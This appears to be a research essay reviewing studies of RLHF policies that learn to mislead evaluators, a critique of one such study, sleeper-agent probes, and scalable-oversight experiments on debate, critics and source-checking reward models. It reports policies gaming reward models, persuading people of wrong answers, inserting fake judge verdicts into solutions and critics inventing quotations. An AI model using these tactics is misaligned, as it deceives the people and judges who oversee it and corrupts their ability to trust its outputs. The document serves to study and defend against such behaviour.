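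The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on programs written by a sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the probe by adding a small neural network and searching over many settings. On their own RLHF policy, even the best version did little better than guessing.

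"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a detector that works on I-Sophistry may fail on U-Sophistry. This seems right, but the probe could have failed for more than one reason. A trigger switches a sleeper agent into a separate mode of behaviour, which may leave a clear trace in its activations. A policy that gives a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one has no such mode. The probe could therefore have failed because the policy made persuasive mistakes without representing them as mistakes.

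### What the reward model and the policy could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the claim that ordinary training caused the effect. They had planned to build on the study using AI feedback instead of human feedback, and first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They reproduced the training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, but did not repeat the human evaluation.

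In reruns of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained policy gave the same letter on about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a policy that always gives the same letter gets half of them right whether or not it understands the questions. Accuracy in the original experiment fell from about 52% to about 50%.

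Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, or about the first tenth of an average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the right answer unambiguously. GPT-4o labeled 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions unanswerable from the shortened version. With the full stories, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly, so it was accurate enough for the check to be informative.

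A policy can use partial clues to do better than chance even when the text doesn't settle the answer unambiguously. Correctness rose in the control by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded only correctness. That policy probably also received shortened stories, and if so, it must have found useful clues in the openings, the questions or the answer options. The missing text limited what the policy could learn, but probably didn't make learning impossible.

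The reward models had even less information. During PPO, they received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story. Neither model could check whether a quotation was real, so an invented quotation could receive as high a reward as a genuine one.

This affects the size of the deception premium. If the story alone determines which option is right, a reward model that isn't given the story can only score options on how plausible they look and how good the arguments sound. If the writers on both sides are equally good, it would score the false option higher on about half the questions, or somewhat fewer if right options tend to look more plausible. This would happen even if the human raters had no bias towards confident or polished writing.

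The shortened stories add a separate incentive to guess and argue well, because the policy often couldn't tell which option was right.

### Retraining with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the policy in a more realistic setup, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in 128,000. They also told the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy had chosen first and justified its choice afterward.

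With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Chandna and colleagues report that accuracy increased from 49% to 72%, though their training curves start at 36% and end at 70%. Chance on a two-option question is 50%, so the 36% suggests that many early answers had no readable choice. The researchers do mention that responses sometimes ran out of space before reaching one.

They also changed the reward model's instructions. The new prompt called for low scores for wrong answers and for treating as unreliable any quotation that did not match the story word for word. Tags marked the quotations that had passed this check. These instructions target the invented evidence that had persuaded people in the original study. The 23-point gain is therefore the combined effect of the full story, a newer model, reasoning before answering and the new instructions.

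To separate these effects, Chandna and colleagues ran one ablation in which they shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the full story to improve, even with the other changes. They could not test whether the full story was enough on its own, because the average passage doesn't fit in Llama 2's context window.

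The ablation fits less well with their claim that the reward hacking in the original training was entirely due to the missing text. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and this no longer happened in the ablation, even though the text was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which, and argue that either answer would show the original result to be fragile.

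Their definition is also narrower than the usual one, which includes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance. The fall in accuracy that disappeared was only 1.8 points in the original evaluation, or between four and five questions out of 250. Wen and colleagues mainly found that wrong answers became more convincing, which could happen whether accuracy fell slightly, stayed level or rose.

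Practical limits explain some of the gaps. Each training run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and the group could run only one at a time. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they expect it to have the same problem because it had no access to the story either.

### The programming experiment

The critique is much weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30–35% of problem descriptions at 384 tokens. They suggest that the 384-token limit on the policy's programs could have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read, and that a policy that had seen only part of a problem might write complicated code to cover cases it had to guess at.

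These are reasonable explanations for the less readable code, but they are weaker explanations for why the programs passed the evaluators' tests. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect, though they did not retrain the programming policy.

The programming reward also had real evidence about correctness, because it ran each program. But like the evaluators, it checked too little. The critique therefore affects the rise in false positives from 29.6% to 47.9% less than any other part of the study. However, this reward was a fixed check of two tests, so the rise can't show how much reward a learned model gives a convincing false answer.

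### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published one version of their critique with a reply by researchers from the original study. These researchers defend the flaws in the rewards as part of the design and describe the work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to study the result. They say they never prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive and never explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using a reward a policy can exploit is not the same as intending the policy to mislead people, since the evaluators' weaknesses differed from the reward's.

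They also defend the setup as realistic. They say truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including the trlX library they used, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic might still face it. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that intentionality is a spectrum and that the effect of details such as truncation on deception is worth studying.

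The point about intention seems right, since nobody involved appears to have wanted a misleading policy and a careless setup can produce one. But Wen and colleagues also claimed that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A model organism with deliberately flawed rewards can show that an effect is possible, but it is weaker evidence that standard practice produces it.

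The argument about truncation would be stronger with evidence of how often developers train on questions whose answers have been cut off. Software that shortens long prompts by default makes this mistake easy to make, but a developer who noticed that about 87% of the questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix it.

The comparison with hurried people is better but also overstated. A person with three minutes can look up one quotation or search for a name, which the reward models could not do. The judges in the debate study, whose judgements the task-specific reward model imitated, couldn't read the whole story either, but they had a tool that verified quotations, and in some conditions they heard an opposing argument. The comparison is harder to defend for the general reward model, because Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts and can see everything in them.

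The missing passage also makes one part of the original result more striking. The policy learned to write arguments for a reward model that had no access to the story, but those arguments also persuaded reading evaluators who could consult it, at least when they had only three minutes.

### Whether the paper disclosed the missing passage

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these features of the setup, which is not quite true. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but not the passage, so a careful reader could have noticed the omission.

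The table is not a clear disclosure, however, because it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the start of each story. A reader could easily have assumed that the table left out the passage for brevity. For the general reward model, the table lists only the prompts and answers used to train it, not its inputs when it scored the policy. The main text describes QuALITY as a task with long passages and doesn't mention that the reward models did not receive them.

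The paper does not mention that the stories were shortened, so the charge of non-disclosure is fair on that point. Readers who assumed a standard RLHF pipeline could not have learned from the paper that the policy usually lacked the text it needed.

### How much of the result survives

The human data still stand, since nobody has disputed that the trained policies' wrong outputs persuaded timed evaluators more often, and the comparison on shared mistakes is well designed. The critique is about why this happened. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues rewarded arguments that a reward model couldn't check, and gave the policy too little text to answer most questions. The rises of 23.5 and 24.1 points they report come from training with poorly informed rewards, so we shouldn't use them as estimates for RLHF in general.

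Chandna and colleagues did not show that better-informed training keeps models from getting better at misleading human evaluators. They reran one of the three experiments, used no human evaluators and did not examine the wrong answers that remained. After their training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and the policy had been trained to write arguments that scored well. On questions it still couldn't answer, a more persuasive argument might have been the only way to raise its score. They argue that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But higher overall accuracy doesn't show that the policy stopped exploiting the reward model on the questions it still got wrong.

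Even if the false-positive rate still rose, people might believe fewer false answers in total. If the rate in the rerun had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, the share of all answers that were wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. That share would have risen only if the false-positive rate had exceeded about 85%. Someone relying on their own judgement would still have been less likely to catch each remaining error.

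Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in deployed systems that optimise for feedback from users rather than paid annotators. They doubt only that this study shows how often or how strongly it happens in ordinary RLHF, and they think its effect sizes are probably inflated.

No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with either setup, though researchers still cite the original paper, for example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Someone could take the policies from before and after training with full stories, find 100 questions that both got wrong, and show both policies' arguments to people who don't know which policy wrote them. At three minutes per argument, this would take about ten hours of evaluators' time. It would show whether wrong answers still become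 more convincing when the reward model can read the text and the policy can usually find the right answer.

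## How does the payment change with what the evaluator can check?

The reward models in the disputed reading experiment scored arguments about stories they could not read. Other researchers, who study how people or weaker models can supervise systems that know more than they do (scalable oversight), have created the same handicap on purpose. Their experiments vary what the judge can find out.

### One adviser or two opponents

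In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The judges, people or language models, could not read the story, but the models advising them could. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for an option the researchers assigned it, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite options.

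Both conditions had three rounds and the same total word limit, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. The team made the advisers persuasive with best-of-16 sampling, in which GPT-4 Turbo, without access to the story, picked the argument most likely to persuade the judge from 16 candidates.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had already made this comparison with human advisers, most of them competitive debaters at New York University. Two later studies replaced the stories with real subjects on which judges could have their own views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about little-known scientific topics, with Claude Opus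 4.5 as the adviser.

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Study and judges | Without advice | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
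| Carro and colleagues, people | 51% (one adviser), 41% (two) | 49% | 58% |

The single adviser in the study by Khan and colleagues was wrong half the time, so the gap in approval between right and wrong options can be calculated from the evaluators' accuracy, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. People accepted the right option 56 percentage points more often than the wrong one, but language models accepted it only 8 points more often.

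The last row is the weakest evidence for debate. The judges who saw two advisers started at 41%, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 47% to 68% for the 58% accuracy and −6 to 24 points for the difference between the two final accuracies. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, the 10-point difference was statistically significant.

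### What persuasiveness does in each case

Khan and colleagues also varied the advisers' skill by using different models and different numbers of draws. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as single advisers got better, because advisers defending wrong options gained more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left them more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers.

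Accuracy falls partly because an adviser who already wins almost every time with the right option can't gain much more, so extra skill mostly helps advisers argue for the wrong one. If judges accept 90% of right options and 40% of wrong ones from a single adviser, accuracy is 75%. If more persuasive advisers raise those rates to 98% and 70%, accuracy falls to 64%.

Because one side of a debate has to lose, accuracy would have stayed the same if better arguing had helped both sides equally. Accuracy rose, so better arguing helped the correct side more. On these questions, selecting arguments for approval raised the reward for false answers when nobody answered the adviser, and lowered it when an opponent did.

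The earlier study by Michael and colleagues is consistent with this. They found that debate had a 10-point advantage over consultancy with human advisers but no advantage with GPT-4, which they thought might not yet argue or deceive as well as people. However, they added the consultancy condition and the GPT-4 advisers partway through the study, so the four groups are not perfectly comparable.

Khan and colleagues found that stronger judge models did clearly better in debates but hardly any better in consultancies, where the judge hears from a single adviser. Taking a majority vote over several judgements by GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy by 4 points in debates and slightly lowered it in consultancies.

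### Why an opponent can remove the premium

A single adviser chooses what the judge sees. Suppose one sentence in a story suggests that the captain sabotaged the ship, and a later scene shows that the engineer did it. An adviser defending the wrong option can quote the first sentence accurately and leave out the later scene. The quotation passes the check, and the judge can't tell whether the adviser left out contrary evidence.

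Human judges in consultancies usually went wrong because the adviser withheld or obscured key evidence. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong option (22% of consultancies and 12% of debates). In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the adviser. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to advisers obscuring the evidence.

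In a debate, an opponent gains by revealing the later scene that a selective quotation leaves out. The false argument's score then depends on how convincing it is after the best available reply, so the selective quotation loses most of its value. Verified evidence is important to this effect. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

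Ordinary RLHF is closer to consultancy than to debate, because one policy writes an answer and nobody is assigned to argue against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for RLHF, since they make the adviser defend a false answer half the time. A real policy might be right far more often. These experiments therefore show how well a false answer can do when a model argues for it, which is what the premium measures, but provide little evidence of how often a model would argue for one.

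### When an opponent fails to remove it

The opponent may miss the evidence. In 67% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the side with the right answer chose its quotations badly. The researchers expect debate to improve with better models, partly because more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes.

The judge may also be unable to tell which side is right. In the mathematical model of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge who cannot solve the task picks between two competing answers at random. The paper proves that a weak judge does better when the advisers try to settle their disagreement together, if the advisers are reasonably well calibrated. That condition matters here because Leng and colleagues found that training against a reward model can severely damage calibration.

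Finally, the opponent may know nothing that the judge doesn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the single adviser's side at random, but such an adviser is easy to beat because it must argue for a false answer half the time. Carro and colleagues note that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

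Carro and colleagues got similarly mixed results from language models. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be chance (*p* = 0.068). Letting several models vote or deliberate did not significantly help. In panels of similar models, lone dissenting judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

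### A critic for judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer baseline, in which a strong model solved each problem and argued for its own solution rather than an assigned one. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem in every condition, judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a critic (the same strong model in another role) first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued its view. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and tests or a hidden solution determined whether each answer was correct.

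The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with the single adviser, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often. A second independent adviser did not have this effect in the programming tasks, so the benefit did not come simply from more text or computation. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time.

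In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to critics that were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and to judges that did less of their own checking. Among correct verdicts, the share in which the judge had worked through the problem independently fell from 82% with a single adviser to 31% with a critic for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. In the three successful pairings, it stayed at 91% or more with a critic. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, and with only five pairings in total, it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from the effect of general ability.

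Where the critic did help, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. This limits how much a critic can reduce the premium, because most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions. An error convincing enough to get past the critic is likely to get past the judge too, and the judge now also has the critic's endorsement of it.

### Reward models that compare answers with sources

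Developers can give the reward model a text to check answers against instead of an opponent, but that text can also make a false answer look better. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a question about when the novel *1984* was written. A document lists 1949 as the publication date, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. The answer seems to match the source but is wrong, since by the paper's account he wrote it in 1948. A reward model that checks only for support in the source would score it highly.

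For each sentence, their reward model first judges whether the documents support it, then reasons about whether it is true. The team trained the model on questions from Tencent's search engine. One group of annotators had labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported, and others had labelled it true or false with the help of web searches and reference works.

The table compares several versions. The F1 score for wrong sentences combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how often the model identified the worst of several answers to the same question.

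| Reward model | F1 for wrong sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Scores each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Judges support, then truth | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Judges support, reasons, then judges truth | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Scoring each sentence separately accounts for most of the improvement in F1. Judging support and reasoning about it adds a little more, but even the best version fails to pick out the worst answer 63% of the time. All the versions apparently received the documents, so the experiment compares ways of using a source but doesn't measure how much having the source helps.

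The team also found that the reward model got worse at catching errors after reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate verdicts on truth. About 87% of the answers were labeled "correct", so a model could do well by approving nearly everything. The model improved on both measures only after the team added a reward for judging support and an extra reward for catching wrong sentences. An accurate reward model can therefore still have a high false-positive rate if it is trained on few false answers.

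### A reasoning judge under attack

Neither the wrong solutions that Elasky and colleagues used nor the wrong answers in that table came from a policy trained to fool the evaluator. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested such a policy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths problems. A weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution, reasoned step by step and voted on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of eight votes in the policy's favour. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems without help.

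Reasoning delayed the judge's failure but did not prevent it. The policy's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it sooner.

Early in training, the policy began to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and such comments soon appeared in about 90% of solutions. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. A solution that skips steps might well convince a hurried reader, but one containing a fake verdict probably wouldn't. The results are therefore strong evidence that a policy can exploit a reasoning judge, but weaker evidence about how much extra reward convincing falsehoods earn.

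Adding a critic helped more. The researchers trained the same policy to write solutions and критique them, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose only to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the known answers, but accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued. The judge also stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability probably matters more than the extra two points of peak accuracy.

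The critic could mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. Against the weakened judge, even a limited critic often invented quotations from the solution. Wen and colleagues saw the same kind of fabrication in their policy's arguments, but here it lowers the score of true answers. Such a critic can increase the premium as well as reduce it, because it lowers the reward for both true and false answers.

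Two simpler changes to the same setup did worse than the judge alone. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side. Accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly when the policy had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, and the researchers suspect that this format got in the way of the mathematics. There seems to be no comparable published test of a reward model that can search the web while a policy trains against it.

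### What else changes along with the information

Few of these experiments change only the evaluator's information. The rerun of the disputed reading experiment with full stories also changed the model and the instructions. The comparisons of one adviser with two are better controlled. Khan and colleagues gave both conditions the same number of words, and the debates run by Michael and colleagues were about a third shorter than the consultancies, so having more to read does not explain why judges did better with two advisers.

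The time evaluators have can matter as much as their access to the text. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes, and before RLHF they judged 57% to 59% of answers correctly. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges had no story, but they had verified quotations and no such tight time limit, and with a single adviser they judged 78% of answers correctly. The questions, models and people all differed, so the gap of about 20 points is only suggestive. Still, a text that evaluators have no time to search may help them less than a few verified quotations.

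The judge's disadvantage also differs between experiments. In most of the debate experiments, the judge has less information than the advisers, while in the experiments on code and maths, the judge has less ability. An opponent who knows where the decisive passage is can show it to any attentive reader, but pointing out the flaw in a proof helps only a judge who can follow the step.

The experiments differ most in how hard the false answers had to work against the stronger evaluator.

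| Experiment | What the stronger evaluator gets | False answers optimised against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | An opponent's arguments and quotations | Partly |
| Elasky and colleagues | A critic's view of the solution | No |
| Ma and colleagues, detection test | Separate judgements of support and truth | No |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A critic's view of the solution | Yes, throughout training |

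The first entry is "partly" because of how Khan and colleagues selected the arguments. GPT-4 Turbo rated each candidate argument next to a placeholder in which the opponent only claimed to be right. The false side therefore could not choose the argument that would best survive a real reply, which may have made debate look somewhat stronger than it is.

The same problem affects any test of a new evaluator on old false answers. Suppose a new check catches 95% of the false answers that an earlier reward model accepted. The false-positive rate on those answers falls from 100% to 5%. But if each new false answer has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, a search through 50 of them has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. If that answer scores as well as the old ones did, the premium has hardly changed. The prover–verifier experiments avoided this problem by training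 new attackers against each improved verifier.

When the reward model's ability to check answers changes, the search for true answers needs to be repeated too. A reward model that can verify quotations may score a true answer higher for quoting its source, but true answers written for a reward model without that ability might contain no quotations. Comparing false answers with those old true answers would make the premium look too large.

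How much a new search recovers also depends on whether the evaluator misses errors at random or consistently misses certain types. Repeated judgements can catch errors missed at random. But a check that doesn't cover dates will miss every wrong date, and a policy trained against it can learn to put its errors in dates.
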